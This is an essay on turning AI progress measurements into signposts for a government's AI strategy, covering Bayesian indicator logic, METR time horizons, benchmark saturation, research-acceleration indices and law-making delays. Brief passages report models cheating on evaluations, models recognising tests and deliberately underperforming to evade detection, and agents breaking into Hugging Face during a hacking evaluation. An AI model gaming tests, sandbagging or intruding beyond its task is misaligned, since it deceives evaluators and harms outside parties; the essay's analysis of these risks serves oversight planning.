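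The planners would expect to see the resignation if things were going wrong, but they also have to ask how often they would see one if things were going fine. A newspaper report of a resignation seldom includes that figure.

Bayes' rule also separates disagreement about the evidence from disagreement about prior beliefs. A sceptical minister who starts with a 5 per cent chance of failure and accepts the ratio of 4 should move to about 17 per cent after the loosened threshold, while the planners are at 50 per cent. The minister and the planners agree about the evidence but started from different estimates, so arguing about the loosened threshold won't settle their disagreement.

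All of this depends on probabilities that the planners have to guess. If they doubled their estimate of innocent loosening to 0.3, the ratio would drop to 2 and the chance of failure would rise only to 33 per cent. The comparison between the two indicators is less sensitive to these guesses than either result, since the loosened threshold would still be the better sign.

Intelligence analysts have tried the method on real questions. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a CIA test programme whose participants weighed evidence with the odds form of the rule. Zlotnick thought analysts should get the most out of their evidence without making more of it than it deserves, which often means stating probabilities. The CIA sponsored the work but took no position on it. Analysts who applied Bayes' rule to three problems reported in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that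 it had many limitations. Their results were least satisfying for the Middle East, the most complex of the three. Artner, Girven and Bruce noted in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017) that structured techniques have had little systematic evaluation, so evidence about the simpler tables is thin too.

### Two signs with one cause

Dewar and colleagues expect most assumptions to need several signposts, partly because an assumption can fail in several ways. Combining the evidence from several signposts takes some care.

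Suppose a second developer also loosens a threshold, and the probability of this is again 0.6 if the assumption is failing and 0.15 if it is holding. If the two events were independent, the planners could multiply the odds by 4 again. The odds of failure would rise from 1:4 to 1:1 after the first event and to 4:1 after the second, an 80 per cent chance of failure.

Independence here means that, once you know whether the assumption is failing, seeing one event doesn't help you predict the other. This is doubtful for events at two AI companies, because the companies use some of the same tests and copy each other's policies. If researchers show that a shared test is faulty, both companies may drop the threshold that relied on it.

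So the planners should ask how probable the second loosening is *given that the first has already happened*. They might say 0.9 if the assumption is failing and 0.6 if it is holding, because other companies would probably share any honest reasons the first company had for the change. The second event then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the probability that the assumption is failing from 50 to 60 per cent. Treating the two events as independent would have greatly overstated the evidence. In the extreme case, where ten newspapers report the same loosened threshold, nine of the reports add no evidence.

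Dependence can also make a pair of signs stronger evidence. A sudden shift to softer Soviet propaganda would normally be reassuring, but Ramsey and Boerner pointed out that it could be an attempt to lull the United States into lowering its guard. An officer who saw it while Soviet submarines were extending their barrier operations would have had reason to find the softer tone alarming. Planners would miss this if they only listed a separate ratio for each sign, so they have to consider the signs together.

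### Signs that don't appear

If a sign is probable when an assumption is failing, its absence is evidence that the assumption is holding. The calculation is the same but uses the probabilities of not seeing the sign. The probability of a year without a loosened threshold is 0.4 if the assumption is failing and 0.85 if it is holding. The ratio is 0.47, which lowers the probability that the assumption is failing from 20 to about 11 per cent.

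The table does this for both indicators and adds a third, in which a developer announces that it will no longer follow its framework at all.

| Indicator (illustrative numbers) | Probability if failing | Probability if holding | Chance of failure if seen | Chance of failure if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold loosened just before a release | 0.6 | 0.15 | 50% | 11% |
| Safety researcher resigns publicly | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% | 11% |
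| Developer abandons its framework | 0.05 | 0.001 | 93% | 19% |

A public resignation would be weak evidence that the assumption is failing, but a year without one would be about as reassuring as a year without a loosened threshold. An announcement that a developer had abandoned its framework would be nearly conclusive, but almost no developer would make one even if the assumption were failing, so its absence is almost no evidence that the assumption holds. Pherson Associates define an indicator as a set of events that would be very unlikely without the thing it indicates. The announcement fits that definition perfectly, but a government that watched for nothing else would probably see no sign before its strategy failed.

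Each of Patton's necessary steps has probability 1 if an attack is coming, so the absence of any one of them rules the attack out. Planners therefore want some indicators that rarely appear without a real failure and others that almost always appear when there is one.

Not seeing a sign is evidence only to the extent that the planners would have noticed it. Suppose they miss half of all loosened thresholds because companies bury the changes in long documents. The probabilities become 0.3 and 0.075, but their ratio is still 4, so spotting a loosened threshold is as informative as before. After a quiet year, however, the chance of failure falls only to 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent under better monitoring.

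Deliberate concealment is worse. If companies that are abandoning their commitments hide half of their changes, while companies with good reasons publish all of theirs, the probabilities of a visible change are 0.3 and 0.15. The ratio is then only 2, because honest companies account for a larger share of the visible changes. This is the practical reason RAND requires a signpost to be genuine.

Planners also learn little from the absence of a sign unless it had a chance to appear. If no developer released anything near a threshold one year, nobody had a reason to loosen one, so unchanged thresholds that year are weak evidence of what developers would do under pressure.

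### Capability and intention

Indicators can confirm or deny both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions, according to a lesson from the U.S. Army Intelligence Center. A capability is what an actor could do, and an intention is what it has decided to do. A model's score on a hacking test is evidence of capability, while a company's decision to loosen a threshold is evidence of intention.

Evidence of a developer's capabilities generally stays current longer than evidence of its intentions. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it. A board can quickly reverse a company's intentions, so last year's evidence about them may be out of date.

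Nobody can observe an intention directly. Ramsey and Boerner describe the indications officer's job as inferring it from actions, and some actions support the inference much better than others. They considered expanded submarine operations relatively unambiguous because such operations would make the Soviet Union better able to fight a general war. Introducing new code systems might be a precaution before a surprise attack, but it could also have several other explanations.

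Actions that require a sacrifice are usually better evidence of intention than actions that don't, because an actor who didn't mean it would have little reason to make the sacrifice. Indicators can show that an assumption is holding as well as that it is failing, but planners tend to forget the reassuring ones. Dewar and colleagues mention both kinds for a book publisher, including new bookshops that survive for three years as a sign of a growing readership and a rise in picture books as a sign of a shrinking one. The invented government could add the indicator *a developer postpones a major release to meet its own threshold*. If that has a probability of 0.05 when the assumption is failing and 0.2 when it is holding, seeing it cuts the chance of failure from 20 to about 6 per cent.

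Capability indicators alone can't answer the question about thresholds, since a company with a very capable model may or may not keep its promises, but they show when the question becomes urgent. Dewar and colleagues allow for signposts that planners start to monitor only after another signpost has appeared. The government could check the frameworks once a quarter for now, and weekly for any developer whose latest model comes close to one of its own thresholds.

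### Writing it down so that people can check it

Suppose the planners had written their indicator as "developers weaken their safety commitments under competitive pressure". A company then replaces a numerical threshold with a longer description of the dangers it will look for. Campaigners call this weaker because nobody can tell when a model meets the description, while the company calls it stronger because it covers dangers that the number left out. Each side can sincerely believe that the indicator supports its view.

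Nobody could have given this indicator a likelihood ratio, because nobody knew which events would count. People decide afterwards whether an event counts, and they tend to follow what they already believed. The same company announcement then raises one reader's estimate and lowers another's.

Pherson Associates also object to words like "nervous" and "abnormal", and say that analysts who need a descriptive indicator must define it in tangible terms. They give the example of a scale with several levels for a growing insurgent presence. It runs from rebels entering the country only for cross-border raids to rebels having abandoned most of their camps in the neighbouring state and their families having moved back. Two analysts could still disagree about the middle of the scale, but their disagreement would be about where the rebels live.

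The government's indicator needs a source, a threshold and a date. It might read:

> During 2027, at least one of the five developers on the government's list publishes a framework that raises a capability threshold, or removes a safeguard that a threshold required, and within 60 days releases a model that had reached the old threshold. The source is a monthly comparison of the published frameworks, together with the evaluators' test results for each released model. The head of the evaluation office decides whether a threshold has risen and publishes the reasons.

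The company's new wording might still be a borderline case, so someone has to be responsible for deciding whether it meets the indicator. But removing "competitive pressure" is an improvement, because planners would have had to know the company's motives to confirm it. The release date is a rough substitute that anyone can look up.

The precise version misses changes that the vague one would have caught, such as a company keeping its threshold but switching to an easier test, or loosening the threshold 61 days before the release. Companies that know the rule may do this deliberately, and Pherson Associates warn that targets learn an analyst's indicators and adapt. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of analytic techniques, describes non-state groups that can change faster than the people monitoring them, and an AI company can rewrite a policy faster than most governments can revise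 a list of indicators. The planners could add an indicator for changes to the tests and keep the exact number of days secret.

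## How well measurements of AI progress serve as signposts

Several organisations already measure AI progress, and the hypothetical government could turn one of their figures into a signpost by attaching a threshold and a date to it. But the designers of these measurements mostly wanted to compare models or follow trends. A measurement that does this well can still be little help in deciding whether a particular assumption is failing.

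### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely shared chart of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. In a simple form, the curve is:

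chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. If b is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 4-hour tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to the chart in May 2026, has roughly these values.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 16 hours. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, and someone who does the job every day may be much faster. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can be much higher or lower on a particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about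 a third, always failed at about another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

A bigger problem for planners is that METR has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. In May it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. If the government had chosen "a model reaches a 40-hour time horizon" as a signpost, it could not have reliably determined from the chart whether that had happened.

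Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The longest horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 with the old collection, and every 131 days with the new one. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. A signpost set for a doubling time below 140 days would have been triggered because METR revised its tests.

The choice of starting date matters even more. The new collection gives a doubling time of 89 days if the trend starts in 2024 and 196 days if it starts in 2019. Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks (160 working hours) takes a little over three doublings, which is about 10 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower. The newsletter Understanding AI forecast month-long tasks in 2028, based on a doubling every six or seven months. At the faster rate, they would arrive in early 2027.

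The doublings aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

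Some models also cheat by getting the score without doing the task. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three different time horizons depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and it didn't consider any of them robust. Counting such a run as a failure may be wrong, because the model might have managed the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving it out removes the tasks on which cheating was easiest. Planners who use time horizons have to choose a scoring rule before they see the results, or they will argue about both at once.

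Training can also raise the figure. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so solving one or two more would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably. Many of the 14 tested hacking and machine-learning skills, which companies train for anyway because customers want them, so a rising horizon may overstate how fast other abilities are improving.

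METR has tried to keep its measurements up to date. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

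### Benchmarks that fill up

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that leading benchmarks often *saturate* within two years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Models scored very low on ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles that people find fairly easy) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems) when these benchmarks launched in 2025, but both were nearly saturated by late 2026.

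Benchmarks like these are useful to a planner only for a while. At first every model fails, so the scores can't separate a weak model from a slightly better one. Scores then climb quickly until every strong model is near the top. A government that chose one of these benchmarks as a signpost would get a single observation from it, and the flat scores afterwards would not show that progress had slowed. Sarma and colleagues suggest benchmarks that add new questions every month, or question sets that evaluators keep private.

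A benchmark can also be faulty long before it saturates. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems taken from real software projects, and counts a fix as successful if it passes the project's automated tests. OpenAI audited a widely used version in February 2026 and found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, and that many of the tests it checked rejected correct fixes, which lowers them. Nobody can tell from the score alone which fault had the larger effect.

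Code that passes a benchmark's tests can also fall short of what a software project needs. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench because of poor code quality or broken conventions. That page is only a short summary of other people's research, but METR similarly reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

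One way around saturation is to combine many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, where the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon. Epoch's pace would then mean a doubling about every four months, close to METR's recent trend. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the index and the time horizons test many of the same models on similar skills.

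### How much of the research AI does

Testing the third assumption in the government's strategy, that AI-assisted research won't outpace evaluation and lawmaking, requires evidence about what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

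Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which could be consistently too high or too low, and using a newer model as the rater could change the figure even if the work stayed the same. The meaning of "lead" matters too. Sarma and colleagues give "substantially automated" research passing 50 per cent as an example of a trigger, but a model could lead a project that people still did much of, or do most of the work on a project that people led. Even so, people are already extrapolating the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on only a few months of data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

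Staff surveys are worse signposts. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts that in informal polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave the polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

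The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw training data, results for unreleased models and internal analyses. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the speed-up was 1.9 times. The researchers attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

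METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. These findings could both be right, since the inputs include more than training compute, but it would then be hard to determine how much of the acceleration AI caused.

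Even perfect measurements of AI progress could not show whether research outpaces evaluation, because they don't cover the speed of evaluation. The government would also have to record how long its own evaluators take to test a model and how long its parliament takes to pass a law, because these times determine how much warning it needs.

### Test scores and real work

Naam thinks the well-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He reports that AI models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real internal tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding task lengths estimated from Epoch's index are 41 and 33 times as long.

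Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so it is already generous. Some of the gap was predictable, since METR measures how long tasks take people who are new to them. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which leaves at least a threefold difference unexplained.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of the same work. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that would take four to eight. Naam emphasises that the length of the tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than forecast.

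Both accounts can be true. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of around three hours, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of around 16 minutes. The 50 per cent length is therefore roughly ten times the 80 per cent length, compared with about four times for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. In the formula above, a larger ratio means a smaller b, or a flatter curve. The curve is flatter on real work because agents sometimes fail at short tasks too. Long tasks can become much more achievable while reliability on short ones barely improves. For a planner concerned with agents working unsupervised, the 80 per cent figure, or a higher one, is the more useful signpost.

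Figures from real work also have weaknesses. Employees choose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. The average also hides large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI also reports an increase in measurable research activity, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that this doesn't establish that science is moving faster.

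Judgement may be the hardest ability to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But according to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

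The gap between tests and real work is a strong reason not to rely on benchmarks to check the assumption about AI-assisted research, because research involves a lot of work that nobody can score automatically. The gap is less reassuring about misuse, because a hacker finds out quickly whether an attack worked, which makes hacking more like a benchmark task than research is. High scores on hacking tests therefore deserve more weight.

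### When a model recognises the test

The government's first assumption is that tests reveal dangerous capabilities before anyone uses them. Faulty questions and saturation both threaten this assumption, but a model's own behaviour is a harder problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back in evaluations. METR has improved its automated monitors to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance, but a monitor that finds nothing may have missed something.

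Suppose evaluators initially estimate a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Their tests miss the capability in 10 per cent of models that have it and correctly clear 95 per cent of models that don't. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the capability to about 3 per cent.

Now suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise the tests and hold back. Then 55 per cent of dangerous models pass, and a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 13 per cent. Evaluators who don't know that models are holding back will still put the chance at 3 per cent. A bad result is weakened less, raising the chance to 69 per cent instead of 82 per cent.

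Low scores offer little reassurance if a model can recognise that it is being tested, but high scores remain a useful warning unless the model cheated or had seen the questions. The separate team that looks for missed capabilities is only a partly independent check, because a model that recognises one team's tests may recognise the other's. Comparing test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use would be better, but developers hold the records of that use.

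### Open models and incidents

The fourth assumption, that few developers have frontier models, could fail because of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch estimates how many months the best open-weight models lag behind the best models overall. A shrinking lag looks like an ideal signpost because the lag is roughly the time between a dangerous capability appearing at a company that evaluators cover and becoming available to everyone.

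The lag between open models and the frontier depends on how fast the frontier is advancing as well as on the gap in ability. If open models are 7 points behind on Epoch's index and the frontier gains 14 points a year, the lag is six months. If the frontier doubles its pace and the gap stays at 7 points, the lag falls to three months, even though open models are no closer in ability. Planners should therefore record the gap in both points and months. The shorter lag still matters because it gives evaluators less time to act.

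Public tests can make the lag look too short. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) could raise their scores on METR's chart by training on the kinds of tasks it uses. Comparing only public models may also understate the lag, because companies use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Epoch's estimate also leaves out theft, and it wouldn't change if a dozen new companies built strong models and kept them closed.

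Incident reports have an advantage over tests because they describe harm or near misses that really happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR later investigated, according to its *Featured Research*. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face noticed it and was willing to disclose it.

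Counting AI incidents is much less useful than studying them. The count can rise because AI is doing more harm, because more people use it, or because a new law makes companies report incidents they used to keep private. A single incident in which a model does something evaluators had said it couldn't do would be nearly conclusive evidence against the first assumption, but that evidence would come after the harm.

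The Hugging Face attack was also a modest test of the fifth assumption, that a serious incident would produce political action. OpenAI increased its safety and alignment work after the attack, but four months later American requirements for independent audits were still taking shape slowly, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Who could check the figures

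Anyone can, in principle, check a public measurement. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and another laboratory could run the same models. Repeating an evaluation would require time and money, since each one involves around 1,000 runs and usually takes METR at least one or two weeks. METR keeps some tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. Tests that are easier for outsiders to repeat are also easier for companies to train on, so a government that wants both openness and secrecy will have to make some tests public and keep others private.

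Figures held by companies are closer to what the government wants to know but much harder to check. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR didn't try to verify whether the company had complied with its own thresholds. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and computing credits.

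The November study had far better access but a similar weakness. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but it reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see. The blogger Zvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff are getting "employee-like" access to Anthropic, but that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners.

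Companies can also offer new figures that only they can calculate. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI recently published the *perplexity* of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to follow progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It might be a good early sign because companies can measure it before they turn a base model into a product, but outsiders could confirm it only with access to the base models.

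Governments could avoid some of these problems by measuring AI progress themselves. Sarma and colleagues name the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies that already do part of this work. A government can keep its questions secret and, with a suitable law, require access to unreleased models. But outsiders then have to trust the government, and ministers whose strategy relies on safety frameworks have a motive to prefer reassuring results. In the hypothetical country, a national audit office could repeat a sample of the tests and report to parliament.

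The government will have to combine sources. The first two signposts in the table rely on work it can commission, the third requires the companies' cooperation or a law, and the last two depend partly on events.

| Assumption | Best available signpost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities before anyone uses them | The separate team finds a dangerous capability in a model that the evaluators had cleared | A model that recognises one team's tests may recognise the other's |
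| 2. Developers keep to their thresholds when it costs them | A developer loosens a threshold and within 60 days releases a model that had reached the old one | Companies can switch to easier tests and leave the threshold unchanged |
| 3. AI-assisted research doesn't outpace evaluation and lawmaking | Outside evaluators with access to internal data estimate that research at two or more developers has doubled in speed | Companies control the data, the estimates have wide ranges, and the speed of lawmaking needs a separate measurement |
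| 4. Few developers hold the frontier | The lag of open-weight models, on tests that evaluators keep private, falls below six months | It misses theft and new closed developers, and ignores unreleased models |
| 5. A serious incident would produce political action | After a smaller incident, ministers set a date for introducing the promised bill | Reactions to small incidents may not predict reactions to large ones |

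## Warning time and how early a signpost must be set

The policy institute chose an accurate signpost, but it came too late for the redraft. The hypothetical government could easily make the same mistake, because it chose the signposts in its table for what they show about each assumption and hasn't yet asked how long it would take to respond.

The warning time the government *has* runs from the day events reach a signpost to the day the response must be in place. The warning time it *needs* is the sum of three delays:

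needed warning time = time to detect + time to decide + time to put the response in place

Planners tend to forget the first delay, between a model crossing one of the government's thresholds and the government finding out. After training such a model, a developer may use it internally for two months before telling anyone. An outside evaluation then takes a week or two, and somebody has to write up the result and get a busy official to read it, so three months might pass before the government knows. Officials might spend another two months checking that the result isn't a fluke and persuading ministers. If a bill is already drafted, passing it and bringing it into force might take seven more months, which makes a year in total, though the seven months turn out to be optimistic.

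### When it is safe to wait

An organisation that has listed its shaping and hedging actions can rarely start them all at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest sorting them by how soon the underlying assumption could fail, how foreseeable the failure is, and how long the action would take to have its effect. The answers go into a small logic tree, which can be reduced to a table.

| | The action would be quick enough | The action would be too slow |
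|---|---|---|
| Planners expect warning | Wait for the signpost | Consider acting now |
| Planners expect no warning | Wait until the assumption fails | Consider acting now |

In the top row, "quick enough" means the action fits into the time between the signpost and the failure. In the bottom row, it means the action would still do some good if it started after the failure. Waiting can therefore be reasonable even without warning, and a good signpost can be useless for a slow action.

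The Army had an unusually long minimum delay. Its budget was already settled for the next two years, so any action that needed new money had to wait at least that long, however clear the warning.

Sorting the government's options this way separates actions tied to the same assumption. Ministers can withdraw approvals quickly if the tests turn out to be bad, so withdrawal can wait. Building the separate team to look for missed capabilities might take a year, and the government has little reason to expect warning, so it should start recruiting now. It should start drafting the promised law now for the same reasons.

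Shell's planners similarly started a slow action early. They wondered whether oil might become an ordinary commodity with a wildly fluctuating price, which could make trading it a good business. A trading system usually takes years to design. Shell began work on one while the idea was only a scenario, and the system was running by the time the oil price collapsed.

Starting early can also do harm. Dewar and colleagues point out that opening diplomatic relations with Latvia might have helped break up the Soviet Union, but that doing so before serious cracks appeared could have backfired. Similarly, an AI law passed before anyone knows what dangerous models look like may regulate the wrong ones.

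The tree includes a yes-or-no question about whether the warning is sufficient. For AI, the answer depends on how fast the technology is moving, so the government needs to calculate it.

### A quantity that keeps doubling

The signpost for the government's third assumption, about AI-assisted research, is a doubling of research speed at two or more developers. Anthropic may already have doubled its speed, at least on well-specified tasks, so the signpost may be half reached. Without a series of earlier estimates, we can't project when a second developer will follow.

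To set a signpost in advance, the government needs a quantity with a long enough record to show a trend. METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate. Suppose ministers judge that evaluators will fall behind once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person one working month, or 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year), and want the response in place by then.

Call the critical level H, the doubling time D and the needed warning time L. Something that doubles every D months was half as large D months ago and a quarter as large 2D months ago. L months before it reaches H, it still has L ÷ D doublings to go. So the signpost belongs at

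signpost = H ÷ 2^(L ÷ D)

With a doubling time of four months and a response that takes 12 months, three doublings will occur before the response is complete. Halving 167 hours three times gives about 21 hours, so the government should start its response when a model reaches 21 hours.

Estimates of the doubling time D range from 207 days, close to the seven months METR originally found, to 89 days, with others around four months. If a response takes 12 months, the signpost must be set at 49 hours for a doubling time of 207 days, 21 hours for four months and 10 hours for 89 days.

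In May 2026 the longest time horizon on METR's chart was about 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement. If the fastest pace is right, the frontier has already passed the signpost and the government is late. At the other two paces, the frontier had not yet reached the signpost, which was too long to measure reliably. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help, but a government that had set its signpost in the summer would have had no reliable way to tell from the chart when the frontier reached it.

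Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks of 167 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. Counting from May 2026, models would reach month-long tasks in March 2027 at the fastest pace, in June 2027 at the middle one and in April 2028 at the slowest. A year-long response would have to start a year before each of those dates. The government is writing its strategy in late 2026, so at two of the three paces it has already missed the start. All three dates fall before the end of 2028, when the strategy is due to end.

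These dates have all the weaknesses of the horizon measurements, and the one-month threshold, H, is a guess. If evaluators could cope until models managed two-month tasks, the critical date would be one doubling time later, which is three to seven months. The guess about D matters more, because it makes a difference of more than a year.

When a signpost lies beyond what anyone can measure, the government can set a date for the decision instead. It calculates the date from the last reliable reading, assuming the shortest doubling time it considers plausible, and can move the date if it gets a later reading. This is a crude substitute, but it prevents a gap in the measurements from postponing the decision indefinitely.

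### How long AI laws take

The 12 months assumed so far included only seven for passing a law and bringing it into force. The figures below, taken from real laws, give some idea of whether that is realistic. They count from signing to application, so they leave out drafting and debate.

California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect unusually quickly, on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it at the end of September 2025. It probably helped that the main companies were already publishing frameworks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The state legislature passed it in June 2025 and the governor signed it in December 2025. It applies from 1 January 2027, a little over 12 months after the signing and about a year and a half after the vote.

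The European Union signed its AI Act in June 2024, but the rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task, like the ones behind chatbots) did not apply until August 2025, nearly 14 months later. The European Commission could start fining companies under those rules only a year after that, and developers whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models, and negotiators added one after chatbots made the gap obvious.

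If a law can take a year just to go from signing to application, 24 months is a fairer estimate for a government that has to detect the problem, decide what to do, write and pass a bill, and give companies time to prepare. A government that already had a law with powers ministers could switch on might respond in three months. The same formula gives very different signposts in the three cases.

| Needed warning time | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
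|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 123 hours | 99 hours | 82 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 months | 14 hours | 2.6 hours | 34 minutes |

If a response takes two years, models have already passed the signpost at every pace, and at the fastest pace they passed it long before the government began its strategy. Disagreement about D also matters much more with a two-year response, because the highest signpost is about 25 times the lowest, compared with only one and a half times for a three-month response. With a three-month response, people who disagree about how fast AI is moving could still roughly agree on when to act.

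This suggests that a government gains more from shortening its response time than from a better forecast. Much of the delay comes from steps it could take before any signpost appears, such as drafting the bill, consulting on it and perhaps passing it with the strictest duties suspended. But a three-month response puts the signpost at 80 hours or more, where measurement is hardest, so the government would need the calendar method or some other indicator to know when the signpost had been reached.

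### Planning for a rising sea

London's flood planners have had to solve this problem with much longer delays. A North Sea flood in 1953 prompted the government to consider a barrier across the Thames. A committee recommended new defences in 1954, the scientist Hermann Bondi was still making the case to ministers in 1967, and the Thames Barrier opened in the 1980s, about three decades after the flood.

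The designers of the Thames Barrier expected it to give the intended protection until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began a project to plan for the rest of the century. Replacing the Barrier could cost billions of pounds and would be very hard to undo. Scientists could say only that the sea would probably rise by 20 to 90 centimetres over the century, and that a rise of 2 metres was highly unlikely but possible, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2014).

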